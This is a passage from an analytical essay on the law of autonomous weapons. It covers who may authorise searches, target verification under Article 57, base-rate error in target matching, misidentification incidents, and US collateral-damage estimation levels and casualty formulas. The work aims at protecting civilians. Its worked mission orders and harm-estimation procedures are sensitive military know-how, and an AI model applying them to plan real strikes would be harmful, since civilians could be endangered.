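Deveraux wants written rules on which commanders may release which weapons. The rules would vary by theatre and weapon type, as the US Army's already do for long-range missiles and scatterable mines. A joint task force or division might control weapons that search deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could release less controversial ones. He warns that reserving every release for the Secretary of War or a combatant commander would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon.

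Varying who must approve a search makes sense, but distance behind enemy lines is a poor guide to the danger for civilians. A weapon searching a town near the front may put far more civilians at risk than one searching a desert 200 km away. Speed is also a weaker reason to delegate approval of a search than to delegate approval of each target. If a division commander takes an hour to approve tomorrow's search, nothing is delayed. Delegation saves useful time only when the need for a search arises suddenly.

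Deveraux proposes a planning checklist for restrictions. Staff would set flight paths, engagement areas and the longest time a weapon may operate without human contact. They would also narrow the permitted targets for each phase of the operation and record why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon, for example because the enemy is jamming communications. He accepts that a commander may need less certainty about a target when the enemy is overrunning a position than when staff have planned the strike in advance.

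Deveraux and the ICRC disagree about how to treat targets that fall between the obvious cases. Deveraux notes that policy could allow only easily recognised targets, such as air defences and tracked vehicles, but he thinks this would make the weapons less useful. He prefers to prohibit particular uses and leave the rest to the commander. The ICRC would start from a short list of permitted targets. One of Deveraux's hypothetical missions shows the danger of allowing more. Weapons watching an enemy supply route may attack when three or more vehicles are present, or when they identify a bulk fuel carrier. He assumes that enemy forces have to use the route and suggests that time restrictions may also apply, but an aid convoy on that road would still meet the three-vehicle condition.

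### Whether a lawful plan supplies enough human judgment

Deveraux answers the central objection, that nobody has judged the individual target, with a principle from Work's CNAS paper. Under that principle, people have exercised enough judgment if the weapon's attack follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Deveraux applies this to staff work, arguing that if a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful engagement, the planning supplies the judgment needed for launch.

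Work supports the principle with the example of the CBU-105, a guided dispenser that American forces used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each munition can select and attack a vehicle by itself. The attacks follow within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators. Work adds that a rule requiring such supervision could push commanders back to unguided weapons, which are less precise and might do more harm to civilians.

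This is a strong argument against requiring a person to supervise every step, but a much weaker one for allowing a long search. With the CBU-105, a person has already selected the group of vehicles, and the munitions cover an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet. LOCAAS would have searched an area more than 2,000 times as large for vehicles that nobody had selected. Work recognises the difference, since he classes the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous and considers mistaken attacks more likely with autonomous weapons.

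Existing air operations provide a different argument for control through planning. Ekelhof, in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, follows an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, aim points, recommended weapons, an estimate of civilian harm and the weather forecast. The pilot flies to within range, the computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bomb, and the pilot presses the switch, probably without seeing the target. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the compound or analyse the law, because other people did that earlier. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed across the whole organisation.

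So the presence of a person at the last step proves little about who controls a strike. But Ekelhof acknowledges that this example is a case of deliberate targeting, where the pilot can rely on the earlier work because it concerned this particular compound. On a dynamic mission, Ekelhof explains, the pilot is briefed in flight with as little information as possible and may not know what type of target it is. Somebody else may still have examined that target, whereas nobody has examined a launcher that an autonomous weapon is the first to find.

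The Dutch advisory bodies called this broader view of control the "wider loop". In their 2015 report, they looked for human control across the entire targeting process, from setting objectives to assessing the damage. The Dutch government adopted the idea in its response, pointing out that people program the target features and decide whether to deploy the weapon. The GreenLeft party argued in the Dutch House of Representatives that the government was wrong to settle for this kind of control.

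Amoroso and Tamburrini make the objection most fully in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*. They accept that planning may provide some control over deliberate targets, but call the Dutch approach "largely unhelpful" for targets of opportunity. Loitering weapons are the hardest case, because the conditions that justified their release may change quickly while they search. The state still owes civilians a duty of care, but its commanders have given up the ability to act on what they learn after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want a person to choose each target by default, with exceptions only under internationally agreed rules.

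Their criticism is somewhat unfair to the 2015 AIV report, which is less permissive than the phrase "wider loop" suggests. It would allow deployment only where a violation of the law is almost certain not to occur, and it calls for more restraint as the time between activation and attack grows. The Dutch position has also moved towards explicit limits. In a letter to parliament, the ministers of foreign affairs and defence, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), wrote that the type of target, duration, area and circumstances of use were a good basis for regulation.

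Still, Amoroso and Tamburrini are right about the main point. Work's principle applies to a *lawful* attack, and another of his principles requires whoever authorises it to have sufficient information about the target and its surroundings, including any civilians. The planners of a CAPTOR minefield had that information before they laid the mines, because little about the deep ocean would change. In a farmed valley, the facts that decide whether a strike is lawful may not exist until ten minutes after launch, so better training will not give them to the staff.

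### A sample mission order

Consider an invented example. A brigade will cross a river at dawn, and intelligence staff believe that three tracked rocket launchers are hiding in the valley beyond, within range of the bridge. At 04:30 a drone sees no civilians outside the valley's one village. The division commander then approves a search by four autonomous weapons on these terms:

- **Targets:** two named models of tracked rocket launcher, and no wheeled vehicles, people or buildings.
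- **Area:** a box measuring 5 km by 8 km.
- **Time:** 05:00 to 05:40.
- **Strikes:** three at most, with a pause after the first while a drone inspects the result.
- **Certainty:** radar and infrared sensors must both match the profile.
- **Excluded place:** the village, in the middle of the box, and everything within 500 metres of it.
- **Stop if:** civilians leave the village, friendly troops enter the box, the launcher crews surrender or the brigade cancels the crossing.
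- **Lost communications:** after six minutes without a signal from headquarters, a weapon stops searching, flies to an empty marsh and destroys itself.

The table shows how some changes on the ground would affect the authorisation.

| Change | Effect | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A launcher drives out of the box | The weapons may not attack that launcher; the search continues | The weapon |
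| Smoke blocks the infrared sensor | No attack until both sensors match | The weapon |
| Families leave the village on tractors | The authorisation lapses for all targets | A surveillance drone or troops nearby |
| The launcher crews surrender | The authorisation lapses | Headquarters |
| Friendly troops enter the box early | The authorisation lapses | Headquarters |
| The brigade cancels the crossing | The authorisation lapses until the commander reassesses it | Headquarters |

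If families are outside the village, the whole authorisation ends, because the commander's estimate of civilian harm assumed that nobody was there. The families may be next to any of the launchers, and a tracked tractor may resemble a launcher. If the crossing is cancelled, the launchers are still military objectives, but destroying them no longer protects the brigade at the bridge. The same risk to civilians might now be excessive for the smaller military advantage.

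The weapon can detect changes in its own position and sensor readings. Information about the other four changes can reach it only by radio, so those conditions are of little use if the enemy jams the signal, but jamming is one of the main reasons for using an autonomous weapon.

The order's limits could still allow a weapon to attack after the families enter its search area. If jamming begins just after the weapon's last contact and the families set off at the same moment at 20 km/h, they cross the 500-metre buffer in 90 seconds. The weapon may keep attacking for another four and a half minutes, during which they travel a further 1.5 km through the area it is searching.

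Staff could widen the buffer to 2 km, which would remove nearly a third of the box and give the launchers a large place to hide. They could instead cut the permitted silence to 90 seconds, but then a short burst of jamming would end the search. Either change would still leave no time for someone to notice the tractors and send the order to stop. If neither is acceptable, the commander should not release the weapons while people are living in the village.

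A commander may also want to extend the time limit, for example by 20 minutes when a launcher appears at 05:38. By then the drone's survey of the valley is more than an hour old, so the extension needs a fresh survey and a new decision. If a drone is available for that survey, an operator may be able to use it to look at the launcher and approve that one strike directly.

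## Verifying a target nobody had identified in advance

In the river-crossing example, the commander approved attacks on two models of rocket launcher, but that approval cannot establish that a particular shape under a tree is one of them. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to verify this and to check that no other rule protects the object.

If an autonomous weapon finds the launcher, it does some of this work on board after launch. Sari divides the duty into four parts, which makes it easier to see who does each one and when.

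### The four parts of verification

To verify a target, the attacker first gathers information about the object and its surroundings, then judges how reliable that information is. Next comes legal characterisation, which means deciding whether an object of this kind, in these circumstances, is a military objective. Finally, the attacker confirms that the object about to be hit is the one already assessed, a step Sari calls "individuation".

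Suppose a drone photographs a long tracked vehicle beside a barn. An analyst checks when the drone took the picture and compares it with a radar image. An officer concludes that the vehicle is a rocket launcher and therefore a military objective. Ten minutes later an aircraft arrives and its crew sees two tracked vehicles beside the barn, one of them a harvester. If the crew picks the harvester, the strike hits a civilian object even though the analyst and the officer did their work well.

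For a planned target, the four parts correspond roughly to the target folder, quality control, validation and positive identification. In dynamic targeting, staff gather information in the fix step and make the legal decision in the target step. They also keep the vehicle in continuous view so that their identification of it remains valid until the strike.

Staff are most likely to skimp on judging reliability, since the published dynamic targeting sequences have no separate step for quality control. Voss (2025), in *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, warns that weak analysis can give staff the wrong level of confidence in an identification, so they don't take steps that would have reduced the risk. Two reports from the same blurred video are little better than one, and Denmark's military manual, which Sari cites, calls for several types of information, preferably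 independent of each other.

Positive identification does not always fulfill the legal duty either. Ekelhof, whom Sari quotes, observes that a crew can sometimes obtain a formal positive identification from a single intelligence source that does not show whether the object is a lawful target. A phone signal may establish whose phone is in a car but not who is holding it.

### Why the duty stays open after activation

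Sari argues that the duty concerns the specific object the attacker is going to hit. The Protocol refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and a 1973 commentary on the draft required identification "in a given case". Courts have taken the same approach. In the *Strugar* case, on the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did not consider it enough that enemy forces might have been somewhere inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about specific targets and found none.

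A commander who activates a weapon that will find its own target can decide that rocket launchers are military objectives and can learn a good deal about the valley, but cannot confirm the identity of a vehicle that nobody has detected. Sari concludes that nobody can fully discharge the duty of verification when the weapon is activated. The duty remains unfulfilled until the weapon has found a particular object and either the weapon or a person has confirmed what it is. The same is true of other duties that depend on knowing the target, including proportionality.

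Verification can also go out of date. The British military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit inside moves elsewhere. The Danish and Norwegian manuals add that staff must keep reassessing a target until the attack, even after it has been put on an approved list. With an autonomous weapon, they may not be able to make those later checks.

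### Matching a radar signal and matching a picture

A weapon's design and the way people use it determine how much of the target verification it performs. Sari compares two arrangements, each modelled on a real Israeli weapon.

The Harpy is a loitering munition for destroying air-defence radars, and operators can launch it without knowing where any radar is. It flies to an area chosen before launch, circles while it scans for radar signals, and compares any signal with a stored library of hostile systems. If the signal matches, the Harpy dives on the radar, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact.

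The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that uses image recognition. Its software learns what a type of target looks like before the mission, then compares those features with the view from the bomb's camera. In normal use, the pilot selects the type of target and assigns a specific target to each bomb. If a bomb cannot find its assigned target, the manufacturer leaves the user's rules to determine whether it may attack something else. Sari therefore imagines a more independent version that searches an area for mobile air defences and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown. It ranks what it finds and tracks its chosen target until impact.

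| Part of the duty | Weapon modelled on the Harpy | Sari's more independent SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library; the weapon listens for signals | People prepare the target profiles; the weapon searches with its camera |
| Judging reliability | People set how close a match must be; the weapon measures it | The same, but the weapon compares learned visual features |
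| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the software later changes the profiles |
| Confirming the individual object | The weapon, just before it strikes | The weapon, which must also keep hold of the same object until impact |

The division of labour looks much the same in both columns, but the second weapon's task is harder. A hostile radar signal comes from the activity that makes the radar a military objective, so recognising the signal comes close to applying the commander's legal decision. A camera can detect only shapes and textures that usually go with a self-propelled gun, and a farm trailer carrying a long pipe may have some of them too.

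The second weapon also has to follow its target between detection and impact, and it could switch to a similar vehicle if the target passes behind a building. Sari adds that if software learns during use and adjusts its own target profiles or match threshold, the people who approved the original profile no longer know exactly what they approved.

Sari's comparison is persuasive, but a radar signal shows only that a transmitter of a certain type is switched on, not who is standing beside it. An enemy can also build a decoy that sends the same signal. The library's accuracy depends on the intelligence used to build it.

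### What the ICRC and Sari disagree about

The ICRC treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It compares activation to laying a mine, because a treaty on mines applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine. It holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to a machine, so it wants commanders to assess every possible strike before launch.

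Sari makes two main objections. The first is that the ICRC allows machines to perform "technical" tasks but not legal ones, although verification involves both. A weapon that matches a signal to a required level of confidence is gathering information and testing its reliability, and both are parts of a legal duty. The second is that the commander does not yet know of the individual target when the weapon is activated. If only people may complete the duty to verify, and they cannot complete it at activation, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which is a stricter position than the ICRC takes.

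Sari would instead let a machine do any part of verification it can do well enough. Article 57 places responsibility on those who plan or decide on an attack but does not restrict the tools they may use. On this view, the law's presumption that a doubtful object is civilian need not rule this out, because a weapon can apply the presumption by holding fire whenever a match falls below a set threshold.

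The ICRC has a better answer than Sari's dilemma suggests. The commander does not need to know which object will trigger the weapon if every object that could do so is a military objective. A torpedo mine in deep water comes close to meeting this condition, as does a Harpy over an area where only enemy radars use the signals in its library. A valley full of trucks does not meet it. The ICRC accepts that activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. This position is coherent, but it confines autonomous weapons to places with few or no civilian objects that resemble the target.

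The ICRC asks for more than the verification rule requires, because it wants users to "ensure" that every possible strike complies with the law. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, they considered a draft that required attackers to "ensure" that targets were duly identified. According to Sari, the United Kingdom objected that this was an unrealistic absolute obligation, and the negotiators settled on requiring attackers to do everything feasible. The text therefore does not require pilots to guarantee perfect identification, which no pilot could do.

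Sari's position has a practical gap. The duty may continue after activation, but if the weapon has no radio link, nobody can do anything more to fulfil it. The commander's last chance to exercise judgement is still before launch, when he or she has to predict whether the weapon's own check will be good enough for that valley on that morning, with tractors on the road. This requires a forecast about all the objects the weapon might encounter, which is largely what the ICRC asks for.

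The two positions therefore lead to different results mainly where civilian objects resemble the target. The ICRC would not allow the weapon to be used there, while Sari would ask how reliable its matches are and whether people could feasibly do better. If people can verify the target with more confidence, Sari agrees that they should normally do so, unless the military disadvantage of the delay would far outweigh the protection it adds. The ICRC likewise says that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from a check that another weapon would have allowed. If a drone can watch a parked launcher for an hour, both arguments favour having a person look at it.

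A weapon can also recognise an object correctly and still attack it unlawfully. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to civilian use before the strike. Better image recognition would not prevent this error, since the bus looks the same throughout. The ICRC's proposed restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, would prevent most errors of this kind, but not those in which the weapon misidentifies something else as a tank.

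### How certain an attacker has to be

States disagree about how much doubt is acceptable. Sari collects these standards from commentaries and national manuals:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol, 1987 | Seek more information even if there is only slight doubt |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| Norway | More likely than not |
| United Kingdom | The benefit of the doubt applies only where doubt is substantial |
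| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation |

Many lawyers reject the 1987 standard as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. The others are hard to rank because Norway's is a probability, whereas the American one depends on whether the attacker's belief was honest and had any real basis. Two officers who both conclude from the same evidence that a vehicle is 60 percent likely to be a launcher could get different answers if one follows the Norwegian manual and the other the French.

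Schmitt and Schauss, two scholars of the law of war, argue that the required certainty should vary with how much military advantage the strike offers and how much harm a mistake would do. Sari agrees and thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold. An officer might accept more doubt about a launcher that seems ready to fire at a crowded bridge than about one parked in a village.

This makes sense for an officer considering one target. It is harder to apply to an autonomous weapon, because somebody has to set the threshold before launch and the weapon then applies it to every object it detects. A match score also cannot replace an officer's estimate of how likely an object is to be a real target, because that likelihood also depends on how many real targets and look-alikes are in the area.

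### What happens when the real targets run out

Suppose a weapon examines every vehicle once in a hypothetical area with 800 civilian vehicles and five launchers. It correctly matches 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly matches 0.1 percent of the civilian vehicles. On average, it produces 4.5 true matches and 0.8 false ones, so about 15 percent of its matches are wrong.

If only one launcher is left, the weapon produces 0.9 true matches but still 0.8 false ones, because there are 800 civilian vehicles as before. The weapon itself hasn't changed, but 47 percent of its matches are now wrong.

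| Launchers in the area | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 15% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 23% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 47% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 100% |

These figures are averages over many sweeps. They assume the same error rates for every vehicle and a constant number of civilian vehicles. In real operations, rain, camouflage and unfamiliar vehicles would change the error rates. An enemy who parks launchers under nets lowers the detection rate, which reduces the number of true matches but not the number of false ones.

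A successful weapon can itself create the conditions in the worst rows of the table. If every match leads to a strike that destroys the vehicle, the first sweep leaves an average of 0.5 of the five launchers. A second sweep then produces 0.45 true matches and again about 0.8 false ones, so 64 percent of its matches are wrong. This assumes that the weapon's errors on the second sweep are unrelated to those on the first. If it always mistakes the same few tractors for launchers, it will already have destroyed them, and a second sweep will add few new errors unless more traffic arrives.

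A match with the same score can therefore meet a legal standard early in a mission and fail it later. With one launcher left, a match is correct 53 percent of the time, which just passes Norway's test of "more likely than not", but few people would call that reasonable certainty. With no launchers left, every match is wrong, however high its score. For 95 percent of matches to be correct with one launcher left, the weapon would need a false-match rate of about one in 17,000 instead of one in 1,000.

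Commanders rarely know how many targets remain, but they can use an estimate. If intelligence staff believe there are five launchers and the weapons have already attacked five vehicles, the next match deserves much more suspicion than the first. A cap on strikes applies this reasoning crudely. Inspecting the wreckage after each strike applies it better, because staff learn how many of the five vehicles were launchers.

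A second check on each match can help even more. Suppose an operator looks at every match and rejects 90 percent of the false ones and 10 percent of the true ones. With one launcher left, the share of wrong matches falls from 47 percent to 9 percent. The operator would examine fewer than two matches per sweep, which would take about ten minutes at six minutes each. The software has already screened out the other 799 or so vehicles, so the operator can approve individual matches without examining all the traffic in the valley.

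The improvement depends on the operator being able to notice the weapon's mistakes. An operator who sees only the same grainy image the weapon used, with a box labelled "launcher" around the vehicle, will probably make many of the same errors. A view from another angle or a few minutes of watching how people behave around the vehicle would help more.

### How often people identify the wrong target

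People also misidentify targets, though the main figures on this are old. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses American military operations, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan. Lawfare reports that misidentification caused a similar share of the more than 2,000 incidents in one study. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 percent, often because someone had mistaken friendly troops for a threat.

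These figures show what share of the harm came from misidentification. They don't count the occasions when soldiers identified a target correctly or decided not to shoot, so they don't give a human error rate to compare with the 0.1 percent in the example. They also predate current AI tools. But they do show that having a person decide does not guarantee a correct identification, and individual cases help explain why.

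In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province, Afghanistan, saw four people who seemed to be digging on a ridge near a position from which the enemy had attacked before. The post had been attacked every day for a week. One person appeared to have a weapon slung on their back, and none wore the headscarves that local women usually wear. The commander approved a strike in self-defence. It killed one girl and wounded four others, all aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

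Unlike the soldiers in Kunar, who may have had little time, a drone crew in Uruzgan province in February 2010 watched two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours. Analysts elsewhere were studying the same video. They generally described the people in it as less threatening than the crew did, and they reported that children were present. The crew did not pass this on to the ground force that would decide on the strike, and the analysts had no direct contact with that force. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties, and stopped when the pilots noticed brightly coloured clothing of the kind Afghan women wear.

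More time would probably not have prevented the Uruzgan strike. Somebody had interpreted the necessary information correctly, but that interpretation did not reach the people making the decision. In Sari's terms, the failure was in judging reliability, because the ground force could not compare the crew's account with the analysts'.

Agreement between sources can mislead people too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers with high-powered scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

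Ramos concludes that people should keep making the decision to fire in close ground combat, where a figure at a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He also thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. His account supports that use of software more strongly than relying on human judgement, since experienced soldiers made this mistake when every source agreed. But it gives no reason to think a weapon acting on the same reports would have done better. The snipers and gunners may have been looking at the same people, and the intercepts may have led them to expect an enemy there.

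In April 2003, a Patriot air-defence battery in Iraq killed a US Navy pilot after errors by both the system and its operator. The system misclassified the pilot's jet as a ballistic missile. An early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly, but the operator had not been monitoring that information and did not examine the track, a check that might have saved the pilot. The operator ordered the firing units into operating mode, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later. CNA attributes the incident partly to the difficulty of combining people with automatic systems.

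CNA argues that the most useful remedy is often to move work to an earlier stage, so that soldiers have fewer decisions to make under pressure. From 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan gave more attention to civilian risks when planning operations and used surveillance to learn what normal daily activity looked like. The force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent harm to its missions. Several changes happened together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

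Staff can do some of this work even for a target that nobody has identified. They can study which roads in the valley farmers use, when tractors are out, and which local machines resemble a launcher from above. In the invented example, suppose they therefore exclude two busy roads that carry half of the 800 civilian vehicles, and the last launcher is on neither road. The share of matches that are wrong then falls from 47 percent to 31 percent before the weapon or its operator has scanned anything.

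## Estimating civilian harm after the target appears

A strike on a correctly identified launcher may still be unlawful because of the people next to it. Sari argues that nobody can estimate the civilian harm or the military advantage, the two sides of the proportionality test, without knowing the actual target's nature, function, location and immediate surroundings. When a commander releases a weapon to search a valley, a strike might harm nobody or twenty people, depending on where the driver parks the launcher. The military advantage is also uncertain, because destroying a launcher that has fired its last rockets achieves much less than destroying a loaded one, and the two may look the same from above.

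A commander can partly get around this by assuming the worst case. If a strike at the most crowded spot in the search area would not be excessive even against a launcher of little value, the launcher's exact position does not matter. This can work in an empty desert or at sea. In a valley with a town, the worst case is a launcher beside a full apartment block, and few commanders could justify releasing the weapon on that assumption.

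### How American staff estimate the harm

The most detailed public procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Some details may have changed since, because the syllabus for the course that qualifies analysts (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026) cites a revised version from July 2024.

Analysts work through up to five levels. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area around the target and look for civilian objects inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they can usually stop. Otherwise they move to the next level, which generally has a smaller hazard area but restricts the weapon more tightly.

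| Level | What analysts consider | What a "low" estimate permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly any conventional American weapon | Nearly any of those weapons |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons in general | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | The construction of nearby buildings, and a warhead that usually explodes underground or inside the target | That warhead with those settings |
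| 5 | The number of civilian casualties | A strike under the restrictions already set, sometimes only by day or only by night |

A "low" estimate still leaves some risk to civilians. At the first three levels, it means that an unprotected person standing outside the hazard area has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors and measures damage to buildings instead.

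At level 5, analysts calculate casualties for each affected building or outdoor place and add them up:

casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from regional tables, which give separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors. For people indoors, it is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches the building.

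Analysts then compare the total with a casualty cut-off in the rules of engagement. If the estimates for all times of day exceed it, the strike needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless orders have delegated that authority. The cut-off determines who can approve the strike, but it cannot be used to judge whether the harm is excessive because it does not reflect the target's value.

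American doctrine dropped the cut-off in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the publication that without such a number, nothing forces officials to discuss before a campaign how much civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon said that its estimation process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method using analysis of past strikes.

### What is missing after ten minutes

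Much of the reference material already exists when a launcher appears. Observation of the particular place usually does not.

| Input | Launcher found ten minutes ago |
|---|---|
| Identity and exact position | Sensors may still be refining both |
| No-strike list | Available at once, but only for places somebody has recorded |
| Images of the area, normally under 90 days old | May exist, but will not show tents that went up last week |
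| Construction of nearby buildings | Often unknown; analysts can use an average value |
| Number of people inside | Regional averages, with no observation of this building |
| Spread of chemicals from a nearby plant | A specialist agency has to model it |

For targets that appear during an operation, a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction allows a "field" estimate, typically by an aircrew, a forward observer or a controller who directs air strikes from the ground. The estimate is usually a spoken judgement, and the instruction calls it a "degraded mode" that creates more risk. Field estimates normally leave out level 4 of the estimation method, but somebody in the approval chain should be a certified analyst. The instruction also warns against using the method as the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target.

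Even a full estimate leaves out weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions, and passing cars and pedestrians whose presence analysts cannot predict. Leaving out secondary explosions is a serious omission when the target is a rocket launcher, because its own rockets may explode. The model may also overestimate or underestimate casualties, and Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating it wherever it does so systematically.

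### The same launcher in two places

The following distances and population figures are invented, since the Pentagon keeps its real hazard tables on a classified network.

A launcher stands in an open field, 600 metres from the nearest house. The house is inside the level 1 radius of 900 metres but outside the level 2 radius of 500 metres, so the estimate of civilian harm is low and staff may use a guided weapon without finding out how many people live in the house.

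The launcher then drives into town and parks 30 metres from a block of flats with 20,000 square feet of floor space. The only weapon within reach explodes on contact, so analysts cannot use the smaller level 4 radius and must go to level 5. The radius for people indoors is 50 metres, and it covers a quarter of the floor space, or 5,000 square feet. Because the block lies only in the outer half of that radius, the casualty factor is 0.25. The regional table gives two people per 1,000 square feet by day and four at night.

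| Position | Day estimate | Night estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Open field | No casualty calculation needed | No casualty calculation needed |
| 30 metres from the flats | 3 | 5 |
| 20 metres from the flats | At least 10 | At least 20 |

With a cut-off of four, the procedure would allow a strike at 30 metres only by day. If the driver reverses 10 metres towards the building, the building falls within the inner half of the radius and the casualty factor rises from 0.25 to 1. The day and night estimates then both exceed the cut-off, and the decision may have to go to the Secretary of Defense. A small error in locating the launcher would have the same effect.

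The commander still has to judge whether the estimated civilian harm is excessive. Three casualties may be excessive for a strike on an empty launcher, but a higher number may not be if the launcher is about to fire at a crowded bridge.

### Sending the data back to a person

Sari identifies three ways to estimate civilian harm once an autonomous weapon has found the launcher. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, make the estimate itself, or break off the attack when civilians or their property may be at risk.

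Involving a person is the legally safest option, because it satisfies even the ICRC's view that people must make these judgements. Sari quotes a June 2026 draft from the treaty talks in Geneva that also calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". He notes that this could mean either that a person must do the assessment or only that a person must answer for it.

Estimating civilian harm after the target appears takes time and a working radio link. The person approving the strike needs to see the block of flats and the surrounding street, not just a close-up of the launcher. Headquarters may have the population table and know whether the brigade still plans to cross the bridge, but somebody has to combine all this information while the weapon circles and burns fuel.

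Sari's main objection to bringing people back in is that it will almost certainly slow the strike. This objection is decisive when the target is an incoming missile, but weaker when it is a launcher parked beside flats, where a few minutes of someone's attention could prevent the most harm. Jamming may make it impossible to consult anyone. The weapon also needs a default for when no answer comes, and if that default is to attack, it will strike without anyone having assessed the likely harm to civilians.

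### Letting the weapon make the assessment

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, sets out the legal case for this option. Like Sari on verification, Jensen reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis but not requiring a human to do it, and adds that autonomous systems may one day do it as well as people or better. Jensen also points out that states disagree too widely about human judgement for anyone to claim that the law already prohibits this option.

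SIPRI traces the disagreement to two views of the law. If the law regulates only the effects of attacks, any combination of people and machines is acceptable as long as the results are lawful. If it also requires people to make certain evaluations, even a weapon with a perfect record would not satisfy it. Better test results could therefore persuade only people who hold the first view.

A weapon with building outlines and population tables could apply the casualty formula, but there is no comparable formula for military advantage or for when harm becomes "excessive". Programmers would have to write that value judgement into the software before launch. They could set a casualty limit for each class of target, but a launcher's value also depends on events elsewhere, such as whether the brigade has cancelled its crossing.

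The main objection is that machines are not good enough at this. Sari reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and considers current AI incapable of the contextual and value-based judgements it requires. That assessment of AI may soon be outdated, but a more capable model would still lack information. For example, a camera image would not show that the residents had fled the day before. Headquarters could send that information, but a link good enough to carry it might also let a person decide whether to strike. The case for this option is therefore strongest for a weapon that can receive short updates but cannot send video back.

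### Programming the weapon to disengage

No one has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage if a weapon is limited to attacks expected to cause no harm to civilians or civilian objects. This limit requires less of the technology, which has to detect civilians and their property but not judge how much harm is acceptable. It is also close to existing practice, since forces have mostly used autonomous weapons away from civilians.

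An exclusion distance reduces the number of targets a weapon can strike. Suppose the weapon finds 20 launchers that match its target profile, and 12 of them are within the exclusion distance of a building. It can strike only the other 8. Some of the 12 strikes might have been lawful, for example if the only expected damage was a few broken windows. The enemy can also adapt by moving launchers next to buildings. If 6 of the remaining 8 crews do this, the weapon can strike only 2 launchers. Using civilians as a shield is unlawful, but the weapon would still have to disengage.

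The rule also depends on the weapon detecting the nearby building. If the weapon has a 10 percent chance of failing to detect it in each of the 12 cases, it will carry out an average of 1.2 strikes that the rule should have prevented.

Staff can reduce these errors by preparing a map. For moving targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff let analysts measure the hazard radius outward from each building instead of from the target. The resulting map marks the places where a strike would produce a "high" estimate, and staff could load those places into the weapon as excluded areas. The map cannot show civilians who are only briefly in the open, such as a family that stops for lunch in a field.

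Sari objects that the rule severely limits the weapon's usefulness, and that avoiding all harm to civilian objects is harder than avoiding harm to people. The rule could cover many objects, since the American instruction protects cemeteries, larger canals and any power line that supplies civilians. Under a strict rule, a pylon 40 metres away could prevent a strike on the launcher in the open field, although few commanders would think damage to one pylon excessive. Staff could set the weapon to disregard minor objects, but that would mean deciding in advance that damage to those objects is never excessive. They could easily defend that decision for a fence, but much less easily for a power line to a hospital.

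Combining two of the options recovers some of the lost targets. The weapon could strike the 8 launchers in the open and refer the other 12 to a person, although those 12 would survive if the link failed. If all 20 appear over five hours, the approval cell in the earlier queueing example receives 2.4 requests an hour instead of 4, and the share of decisions that take more than 15 minutes falls from 22 to 15 percent. People would then spend their time on the strikes most likely to harm civilians.

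### Cancelling an attack and choosing between targets

An estimate made when a weapon starts its dive can become wrong before impact. A bus travelling at 50 km/h covers about 280 metres in 20 seconds. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack only once such a problem "becomes apparent".

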